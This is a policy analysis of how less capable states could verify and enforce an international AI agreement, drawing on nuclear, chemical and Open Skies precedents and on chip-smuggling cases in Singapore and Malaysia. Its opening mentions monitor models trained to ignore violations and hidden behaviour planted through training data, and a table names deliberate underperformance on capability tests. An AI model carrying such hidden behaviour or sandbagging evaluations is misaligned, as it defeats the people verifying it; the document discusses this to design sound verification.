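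The monitor's origin also matters, because a developer could in principle train a model to ignore certain violations, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are both Chinese. AISI's research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting hidden behaviour through training data may be easier than experts had thought. A less capable state could run monitors from different countries and have people examine the cases where they disagree, though this would miss any mistake the monitors share.

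Foreign evaluators can test many Chinese models without Beijing's permission because the developers publish them. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. But if a treaty attached penalties to test results, a Chinese developer might stop publishing its best models, and foreign evaluators would then depend on China for access, as they already do on the United States.

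### The expertise that each kind of rule demands

Capability rules ask more of a monitor than compute rules, although checking a training run is not easy either.

| | Compute rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| **What the monitor needs to see** | Chips, power and network records, training snapshots | The model with and without safeguards, preferably with its chain of thought |
| **Staff** | Inspectors, and engineers who can run other people's training code | Specialists in each danger, such as hacking or biology, and people skilled at getting the best performance from a model |
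| **How long the methods last** | Probably years, though the threshold needs revising as algorithms improve | Often months, because new models outgrow the tests |
| **What a clean result means** | The declared computation was probably genuine | The model did not show the ability under these conditions |
| **Easiest way to cheat** | Use undeclared chips | Submit a different version, or make the model underperform |

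A small state could train inspectors to count chips and expect their skills to remain useful. But an institute that tests for dangerous abilities has to keep replacing its tests and competing with AI companies for staff. Most less capable states probably couldn't do this alone, which is a reason to pool the work in a shared agency.

Capability rules also depend partly on compute rules, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists. A developer could train a model, use it only internally and never submit it for testing. Sales records, power meters and training declarations might reveal the computation used to train it. A state with no cyber experts could still notice that a run of 10^26 FLOP had produced no model for testing, and ask the developer where the model was.

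## Shared inspectorates and monitoring networks

A shared agency can let a small state use equipment and specialists it could not afford alone. The monitoring system for nuclear explosions is the most complete example, and a country without nuclear weapons did much to start it.

### The test-ban network

According to Console's *The GSE Story*, Sweden gave the disarmament conference in Geneva two working papers on a nuclear test ban in March 1976, including one on how countries could monitor a ban together. The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July. According to the CTBTO, the test-ban treaty's organisation, the idea came from Sweden's defence research institute, and Swedes chaired the group from the beginning. Sweden had studied building a nuclear bomb until the late 1960s, so it had more expertise than most non-nuclear states.

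Countries had to cooperate to locate underground explosions. An explosion sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, and analysts use the gap between their arrivals at a station to calculate how far away it was. At typical speeds of 8 and 4.5 kilometres per second, an explosion 1,000 kilometres away produces a gap of about 97 seconds. The gap doesn't give the direction, so analysts combine readings from several stations, preferably on all sides of the explosion. Few countries have territory on all sides of a rival's test site, so most needed readings from stations in other countries.

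The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged measurements from 75 stations. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings of the ground's movement and used four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Reconciling the results of four centres was cumbersome, so the third trial, which began in 1995, used only one. A scientist at the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR led the planning of that trial, but the United States provided the data centre, which was in Virginia.

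The group began this work long before there was a treaty to verify. It held its 32nd session in August 1991, according to its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), and treaty negotiations began only in 1994. Scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union could take part in the trials without their governments agreeing to stop testing. When the politics changed, negotiators had a tested design, and they finished the treaty in 1996.

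The full network will have 337 facilities, about 90% of which are in place, according to NORSAR's *About the Treaty*. There will be 16 laboratories and 321 monitoring stations, of which 170 record seismic waves, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 record sound in the oceans and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. Kenya hosts a seismic station and a station that detects low-pitched sound, so even a state with few specialists of its own contributes something the others need.

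The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, in 2006, even though its yield was less than a kiloton. Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear, so the network also looks for xenon gas. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of xenon that fitted a release from the test site. After the 2013 test, a Japanese station took 55 days to detect any, and the network could not confirm any xenon from other tests.

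The CTBTO sends data and analysis to its member states and leaves them to decide whether a state has carried out a nuclear test. This protects it from pressure to change a verdict, but it also means Kenya must reach a judgement with far fewer analysts than the United States has.

The treaty also allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, several of which, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear tests. The network can miss explosions that small, and because the treaty was not in force, its members could not send inspectors to check.

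Nuclear tests are an imperfect comparison for AI because a training run sends no signal across the border. North Korea can't stop its explosions from shaking the ground in Japan, but a data centre's operator controls most of the evidence of what its chips are doing. An AI monitoring network would have to rely on satellite images, sales records and meters that operators had agreed to install. Governments could still copy the way the experts worked. Less capable states could start trials now. For instance, ten countries could independently estimate the number of chips at the same 20 data centres, then compare their answers with the true figures.

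### Shared aircraft and satellites

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph anything on the route. The observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then submitted a flight plan. Officials from the observed state inspected the cameras and flew with the observers, and both sides received the images. Any other member could buy a copy for little more than the cost of making it.

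Members of the Open Skies Treaty without suitable aircraft could borrow one, share one or use one supplied by the state they were observing. Ten countries, including Belgium, Canada and Norway, jointly owned a camera pod that fitted under a C-130 transport plane. By 2020 members had made about 1,500 observation flights.

The best cameras allowed under the Open Skies Treaty could distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart, which commercial satellites can now roughly match. The flights' advantage was that the images' origin was hard to dispute, because the observed state had checked the camera and had a copy. A small member such as Estonia did not have to ask the United States for a photograph or persuade others that it was genuine. However, members could use the images only for the treaty's purposes, so they could discuss them with one another but not freely publish them.

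The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. The complaint was accurate, but most European members thought the treaty was still worth keeping. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021.

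The Open Skies Treaty kept 32 of its 34 members, who can still fly over one another, but it lost most of its purpose when Russia left, because Russia was the country most of them wanted to observe. An AI treaty that lost the United States or China would be in a similar position. Its inspectors would still have aircraft, cameras and budgets, but they would have lost access to many of the most important data centres.

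A jointly owned satellite would not need a state's permission to observe it. In 1978 France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would have monitored arms control agreements and crises on behalf of all UN members. A group of UN experts recommended that the agency first analyse images taken by others, then build its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites. The experts found no technical or legal obstacle, and put the yearly cost at well under 1% of the world's military spending.

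The United States and the Soviet Union, which already had good spy satellites, didn't want the International Satellite Monitoring Agency that France proposed in 1978. They would have lost much of their control over who saw satellite images, and even the agency's first stage needed images that mainly they could supply. In the mid-1980s, Canada explored a narrower approach. Its PAXSAT studies concluded that civilian technology could produce one satellite to check whether other satellites carried weapons and another to monitor military forces in Europe. Canada meant each to serve a particular treaty. No treaty banning weapons in space followed, and the agreement on forces in Europe relied on inspections and the members' own satellites.

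The first stage of the French plan is much easier today because companies sell satellite images. The European Union already has a satellite centre near Madrid that analyses commercial and government images for its members. Less capable states could set up a similar centre to monitor data centres without either frontier state's permission, although American law would still affect images from American companies.

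### Inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM owned no spy planes or satellites. The United States lent it a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and pilots, and governments lent it many of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries.

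Inspectors found a great deal under this arrangement. In 1995, for example, UNSCOM used trade records to establish that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The supplier countries' records were as useful as any photograph, and an AI inspectorate could use records of chip sales in the same way.

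The drawback of depending on the United States became clear later. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's remote monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications without telling the commission's leaders. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and UNSCOM never went back. The spying made Iraq's accusations true, but it may not have decided the outcome, because Iraq had its own reasons to obstruct inspections.

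The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but did not share his findings with them.

Inspections resumed in November 2002. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to describe an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The agency's analysts soon found mistakes, mostly by checking public information. One letter bore the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. He also said that the agency had found no evidence that Iraq meant to use certain aluminium tubes for anything but rockets. American officials had described the tubes as parts for uranium centrifuges.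 The invasion began 13 days later. American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

The IAEA's budget was a tiny fraction of what the United States spent on intelligence, but its inspectors could enter the factories and question the engineers, and it had kept its records from the 1990s. The claims were also specific enough to test, and ElBaradei's staff did not work for a government that had already made much of its case for war in public.

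The inspectors were right, but this did not prevent the invasion of Iraq, partly because they could not rule out every hidden weapon. At the same meeting, Blix said the remaining work would take months. The American and British governments treated the unanswered questions as evidence of guilt, and they could invade without the agreement of the inspectors or the Security Council. The findings did make it harder for the two governments to win support in the Council, which never approved the invasion.

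The IAEA's earlier record in Iraq was much worse. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, mainly to check what Iraq had declared, and found nothing wrong, while Iraq did secret weapons work in other buildings on the same site. The agency now distinguishes between a correct declaration and a complete one, and Baker and colleagues base their framework for AI on that distinction. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information to help them check completeness. But states can decline to sign it, and an AI agency whose members could opt out of the search for undeclared chips would have the same gap.

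### Who may declare a violation

Inspectors usually report to a council of governments, which decides whether to declare a violation. At the IAEA, this is the 35-member Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology and that all IAEA member states elect the other 22. A finding of non-compliance needs only a simple majority of those voting, and abstentions don't count. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 by 17 votes to 6 and Iran in June 2025 by 19 to 3, although Russia and China voted against both findings.

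The IAEA's Board of Governors can refer a case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions. A powerful state can therefore block action on a finding much more easily than it can block the finding itself. It can also persuade other Board members to treat an ally leniently. In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The Board expressed concern but made no formal finding, which critics saw as favouritism towards an American ally. The amount was very small and South Korea cooperated, which is a reasonable defence of the Board's decision.

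The Executive Council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has 41 members and makes substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes. But any OPCW member state can request a challenge inspection on another's territory at short notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The table sets these rules beside the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which a two-member council would decide by consensus.

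| | IAEA | OPCW | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deciding body** | 35 states | 41 states, or the conference of all members | The United States and China at first |
| **Votes needed to act** | More than half of those voting | 28 of 41 in the council; two thirds of those voting in the conference | All council members |
| **Inspection of a suspect site** | The Board can demand one, but a state may refuse, as North Korea did in 1993 | Goes ahead unless 31 council members object | Needs the council's approval |
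| **Can one state block a decision?** | No, though five states can veto a Security Council response | No, but 14 council members can | Yes |

At the OPCW, the accused state has no vote on a challenge inspection, so stopping one requires the votes of 31 other council members. Under the draft, the United States or China could apparently stop an inspection of its own data centre with a single vote.

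But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is an open accusation, the inspectors might find nothing, and the accused state can retaliate. Even a strong right of inspection may be of little use to a government afraid to invoke it. Routine inspections avoid this problem, since the agency chooses the sites and nobody has to make an accusation. An AI agency could pick some data centres at random each month and add others based on confidential tips.

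The OPCW also shows how a majority can get round a veto. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible. In 2021, after investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

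Powerful members can also pressure the staff. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, led a successful campaign to dismiss the director general, José Bustani. Washington accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return. An AI agency would be harder to pressure if its director had a fixed term that only a large majority could cut short. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council of two could recall the director general.

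### Designs for an AI agency

Norway's prime minister compared the institution suggested in the September Call to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries now support the Call, and lists rival proposals from Türkiye for a UN convention on AI and from Singapore for a framework convention. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the General Assembly will discuss AI informally on 15 December, ahead of a larger meeting in May 2027. These proposals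 and talks have not yet settled who would inspect what.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help its members share in AI's benefits. It would grow in stages out of the network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test models, then share their methods and data, then agree on standards. The agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections only after that. Belfield contrasts this with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole countries, much as the UN's aviation agency audits each government's supervision of its airlines.

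| | Belfield's agency | Certification of countries | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Starts with states that have AI safety institutes | Any state that wants its AI industry certified | Led by the United States and China, open to all |
| **Powers** | Monitors companies and data centres, and may inspect them | Judges whether a government regulates its companies properly | Approves or stops training runs, and tracks chips |
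| **Staff** | Builds on the national institutes, which could specialise | Auditors who examine regulators | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors at monitored runs |
| **Likely funding** | National institutes' budgets at first | Members' contributions, if it copies the aviation agency | Contributions from council members only |

The funding entries for the first two designs are inferences from how they would operate.

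Certification would be the least demanding option for both sides, because auditors could examine a government's rules, records and inspectors without seeing a company's code. *Look to the Skies* also recommends aviation as a model because its rules have kept up with the technology and allowed the industry to grow. But governments generally want their airliners to be safe, so they have little reason to deceive the aviation agency. Certification would work for a country whose regulator was merely weak, but it would be a poor way to catch a government that was helping its own company cheat.

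Belfield's gradual approach suits less capable states best, since several of them already have institutes that could start work immediately. The seismologists began in a similar way. The approach's weakness is that it gives the most capable states little incentive to join. States without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips, which would put pressure on Singapore or Kenya but hardly any on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China would also face less pressure because it has a growing chip industry.

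The draft by Scher and colleagues gives its agency by far the strongest powers. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be present at every training run above 10^22 FLOP, and either could refuse to let it start. Both countries could therefore block a Canadian developer's training run, while Canada could not block theirs. Other states could attend some of the council's discussions if the council invited them. They would pay nothing towards the regular budget, so they would also lack the influence that contributors usually have. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of which states hold power, and it may be the only version that the United States and China would accept, but it depends on those two countries remaining rivals.

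One compromise would keep both frontier states on the council, add, say, 13 elected members, and adopt the OPCW's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters object. Stopping an inspection would then take 12 of the 15 votes, and the accused state could not cast any of them. It would be hard to persuade states to accept this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for the UN to convene an agency by 2028, starting with talks between the United States and China. Whatever those two agreed on first would probably constrain everyone else.

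A more basic flaw in the nuclear comparison is that the IAEA hardly inspects the most powerful states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep their weapons, and inspectors see only the civilian sites that these countries choose to offer. The IAEA therefore offers no precedent for an AI agency's most important work, which would have to be done in the United States and China.

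Inspectors may also not understand what they see. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector who counts centrifuges need not be as capable as the country that built them, but an inspector who assesses an AI model must be. It is right about centrifuges, and the same reasoning applies to counting chips. Its claim about models is too strong, because British evaluators have found dangerous abilities in models that no British company could have built, although they needed access and unusual skill to do so.

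*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the IAEA's tools would be useful for AI, leaving aside whether AI needs its own IAEA. It covers 24 tools and discusses three in detail. The most feasible is a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then correct the labels and discard irrelevant items. An independent organisation could do this for AI without any government's permission.

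Krawec rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, since they already publish some information about their models. She gives a low rating to confidential lists of all the hardware in a data centre, because an agency would need the authority to demand them. Her ratings measure how easy each tool is to set up, and the most useful tools score lowest. A database would contain little about a secret site, whereas inspectors could check a hardware list. The database would still be a sensible first project for less capable states, because building it would train analysts and give a later agency records to compare with official declarations.

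Krawec describes how the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what other sources suggest. The agency gets much of its confidence from these comparisons. If a country declared 50,000 chips and inspectors counted 50,000, but sales records showed 80,000, an inspectorate would know to ask about the difference without first working out which source was wrong.

All of these tools require access. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in November 2026 IAEA inspectors were still unable to visit several important ones, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the attacks began. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before, and inspectors had planned to visit it the day the attacks began. Seventeen months later,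 they still did not know exactly where it was. Such a delay would be even worse for AI, because in that time a developer could complete several training runs and move the models elsewhere.

### Money and staff

Existing inspectorates are cheap. In the mid-2020s, the IAEA spent roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear inspections and related analysis, covering more than 1,000 facilities. The OPCW's whole budget was a little over €80 million a year, and the CTBTO's was about $130 million. Together, these amounts total about $400 million a year.

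The 99 data centres on Epoch AI's map cost about $600 billion to build and equip, based on Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. That would pay for all three inspectorates for 1,500 years, and the cost of a single gigawatt site would pay for them for almost a century. The comparison is a poor guide to how much an AI inspectorate needs, because the cost of counting chips doesn't depend on their price. But it suggests that a developer or a frontier state could spend far more on hiding a violation than any inspectorate could spend on looking for it.

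A rough annual budget for an AI inspectorate might include $150 million for 300 technical staff, at a full cost of $500,000 each. Two clusters of 1,000 H100s for repeating samples of training runs would cost about $62 million at 2025 prices, or about $16 million a year if they lasted four years. Another $34 million for travel, satellite images and security would bring the total to $200 million a year. Thirty governments could split that for less than $7 million each. Germany and Canada could afford this, and poorer members could pay less. If frontier states paid a large share instead, the agency would be more exposed to the kind of pressure that led to Bustani's removal.

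Other members of the CTBTO, which runs the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, could replace a withdrawn American contribution if they wanted to. The United States paid 22.47% of the organisation's budget, according to The Milsource's *The CTBT is in danger* (2019). On a budget of $130 million, that is about $29 million, which 30 other governments could cover for about $1 million each. They could not so easily replace American satellites or American permission to enter data centres in the United States.

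Salaries are a harder problem than the total budget. A mid-career specialist at a UN agency in Vienna earns over $100,000 a year, tax free. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, about as much as the OPCW spends in a year. Meta disputed his account, and very few people would get such offers, but ordinary engineers at frontier companies still earn several times the UN salary. An AI inspectorate would probably need its own pay scale, as the $500,000 in the example assumes, and would have to look for people who wanted the work for reasons other than pay.

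Agencies often fill gaps by borrowing staff from governments, which recreates UNSCOM's problem, because even an excellent expert's career may depend on the state under inspection. Training creates a milder dependence. Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, says that every IAEA inspector since 1980 has trained there. The IAEA has still contradicted the US government, so training in a powerful state doesn't make an inspector obedient, but it may teach all inspectors to look for the same things.

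Inspected states can also influence who inspects them. Under IAEA agreements a state may refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. China and the United States could likewise each refuse anyone who had worked for the other's AI companies. Together, these refusals might exclude most of the people who have trained a frontier model. An agency could reduce this problem by allowing each state only a few refusals a year and by training its own specialists, particularly from countries that neither of them distrusts.

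Keeping those specialists would be a separate problem. The OPCW normally employs its professional staff for no more than seven years, to bring in new people and spread the posts among its member states. An AI inspector's technical knowledge might go out of date well before then, so regular turnover could be useful. But if the best inspectors expected to join an AI company when their contracts ended, they might hesitate to accuse a future employer. Requiring them to wait before taking such a job would help, provided the agency paid them in the meantime.

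## Enforcement by states that cannot compel a frontier state alone

An inspectorate can report a violation, but governments have to act on it. Less capable states have the most authority on their own territory, and an AI agreement would depend on them using it, because a developer that faces limits at home may rent chips abroad or import them through a third country. Singapore and Malaysia have both been trying to police this trade, though the limits at stake so far are American export controls, not a treaty.

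### Chips that moved through Singapore and Malaysia

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police could act only on a breach of Singaporean law, and they pursued fraud. Prosecutors allege that several companies bought servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus by making false claims about who would use them. The servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, then went to Malaysia. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reports that the case began with an anonymous tip-off and led to raids on 22 locations in February 2025. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two of the companies had allegedly bought 917 servers worth more than $100 million.

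The first charges against companies came 16 months after the raids. A developer could have completed four 100-day training runs in that time. Prosecution may still discourage other traders, but it is too slow to stop a particular computation.

Singapore also shows why a monitor needs more than one kind of record. Nvidia billed 22% of its sales in one quarter to customers in Singapore, but products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of its revenue, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. A monitor with only the invoices would overestimate the number of AI chips in Singapore, and one with only the customs records would miss most of the sales billed there.

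A second investigation got less far. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, is one of several that sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They needed records from the countries at both ends. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Supermicro, the American supplier, gave limited cooperation, and that Singapore repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and FBI for help but received little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations, and she left the country.

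Nine months later, the US Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies, which it could do because a blacklisting requires only a risk of diversion, whereas Singapore had to prove a crime. A treaty could give host states a similar power to suspend a company's chip purchases on reasonable suspicion. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was working on a mechanism for the United States to "do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This might suit both countries when the suspect is Chinese, but if it were an American developer, Singapore would be asking the US government for records while investigating that government.

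Malaysia started with almost no controls on these chips. In July 2025 it began to require a permit for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country, a few days after Bloomberg reported that Washington planned to restrict shipments to Malaysia, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025). In June 2026 customs officers seized 72 servers labelled "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. In October they seized another 30 and linked at least five seizures, worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million), to one syndicate, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

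Customs officers needed a law, an inspection and a false label to do this, not an understanding of AI. But airport inspections seem to catch only a small part of the traffic. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The Malaysian seizures come to about 1% of that. This is not a detection rate, because the shipments were different and the American charges are unproven.

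One large shipment got through after the permit rule took effect. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that a server rack found in Shanghai, containing 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, was one it had delivered to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025. Gigabyte traced the rack by its serial numbers, so a register of chips can work, at least after the fact. Each chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, which gives the rack about 11 times the computing power of the largest unmonitored cluster that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow. The rack could reach the draft's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months.

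The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia admits it has no specific laws against physical re-export, which is hard to reconcile with the permit rule. The larger gap is probably that the government has no complete list of imported AI chips to check exports against, because importing them requires no permit, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. A law being drafted would require data centre operators to disclose their locations, their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. These disclosures are close to the declarations that an AI treaty would need.

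Foreign developers can still use chips that stay in Malaysia. In 2025 four engineers from Beijing flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data to use on 300 rented servers, which held at most 2,400 Nvidia chips in total. Shilov, in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*, points out that this broke no Malaysian law. If the chips were H100s, they could have performed 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Malaysian rules don't require data centres to name their users, though industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

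The United States tried to close this route in November 2026. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. That many chips would take 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

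Some of the rule's requirements would be useful in a treaty. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre must seek a new authorisation if it later starts serving restricted customers, even if its chips are already installed. An exporter must also treat a refusal to identify customers as a warning sign. But a host state can't rely on American rules staying the same. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the US government now says its 2023 rules had prohibited such rentals all along, which will surprise companies that thought they were obeying the law.

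Malaysia quickly told its data centre operators to comply. It did so even though China is its largest trading partner, with 17.7% of its total trade in 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, whose data centre industry depends on chips. So a host state can build the capacity to enforce a rule within a year or two, but here the pressure came from the supplier. A treaty that also limited American companies' training in Johor would require Malaysia to act against the country that supplies its chips.

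### The costs of pressing a frontier state

Pressuring a frontier state is much harder than inspecting a warehouse, because the state can retaliate. The table compares the main options. Its entries are rough judgements and assume that a few middle powers act without the other frontier state.

| Measure | Cost to the target | Cost to the user | Speed | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closing rented data centres** | Low to moderate | Lost investment | Days to weeks | Loss of chip supplies |
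| **Withholding equipment, materials or memory** | High, but grows slowly | Lost sales for a leading industry | Months to years | Export controls, tariffs, loss of components |
| **Refusing to make chips** | Very high for the United States, lower for China | Severe for Taiwan's economy and security | Months | Loss of American protection |
| **Excluding AI services from a market** | Moderate, and mostly on companies | Businesses lose useful tools | Days for an emergency order, years for a disputed case | Tariffs, visa bans |
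| **Trade and financial sanctions** | Low from a few states, high from many | Rises with the amount of trade | Months | Counter-sanctions |
| **Force or sabotage** | Uncertain | Possibly ruinous | Fast, after long preparation | Military action |

Retaliation affects the deterrence condition in two ways. It makes the penalty harmful to the states that impose it, and a violator that knows this will doubt that they would punish a violation they detected.

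### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

A chokepoint is a stage of the AI supply chain held by so few suppliers that one state can interrupt it. The chain depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and also on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough that they don't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for this memory. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print the finest patterns.

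These positions are valuable to a middle power even without a treaty. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends seeking them in almost every technological future, partly because they make the United States reluctant to cut a country off from its AI, as it briefly did in June 2026. However, a chokepoint that is enough to protect a country's own access may not be enough to make a superpower stop a training run.

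Chokepoints act slowly because they affect future chips. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, chipmakers would keep using the ones they have, though ASML could do damage sooner by refusing to service them. Making an advanced chip takes about three months, so even a halt at TSMC's factories would not interrupt a 100-day training run already under way. If a frontier state's stock of chips would otherwise double every year, a complete cut-off would leave it with half the planned number after one year and a quarter after two. That penalty is serious if the state expects a long race but weak if it thinks it is six months from winning.

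Middle powers have already used most of this leverage against China. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines there, and American rules have barred sales of high-bandwidth memory, including Korean memory, to China since December 2024. Threatening restrictions that already exist adds nothing to the penalty for breaking a treaty. The supplier states could instead offer to lift some restrictions if China complied, and reimpose them if it cheated.

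American law would make that offer difficult. Under the foreign direct product rules, the United States claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes how 2022 rules applied this to advanced chips and restricted what American citizens and companies could do to support the industry anywhere in the world, even where no American product was involved. Washington could forbid South Korea from selling China better memory even if South Korea decided that China had earned access to it.

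These rules don't oblige anyone to sell to the United States. Japan's export controls in force since May 2025 cover chip materials, masks and equipment. Ryuta Hamamoto of the Japanese company TIMEWELL points out that they name no destination, so exporters need a licence for every country. Japan could therefore use its existing licensing procedure to refuse exports to the United States. But ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and the United States could block their export. Japan and South Korea also rely on tens of thousands of American troops for their defence. Taiwan relies on American weapons and hopes for American help against an invasion, so it could hardly stop making chips for American companies.

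Previous attempts by middle powers to use chokepoints have not worked very well. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean companies kept their factories running, found other suppliers and began to make more of the materials at home. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office under Chinese pressure. Taiwan suspended the restrictions two days later.

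That same month, the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because the government feared that the owner would move production and knowledge out of Europe. Within days China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. These were cheap parts for cars, not AI chips, but European carmakers soon warned of stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

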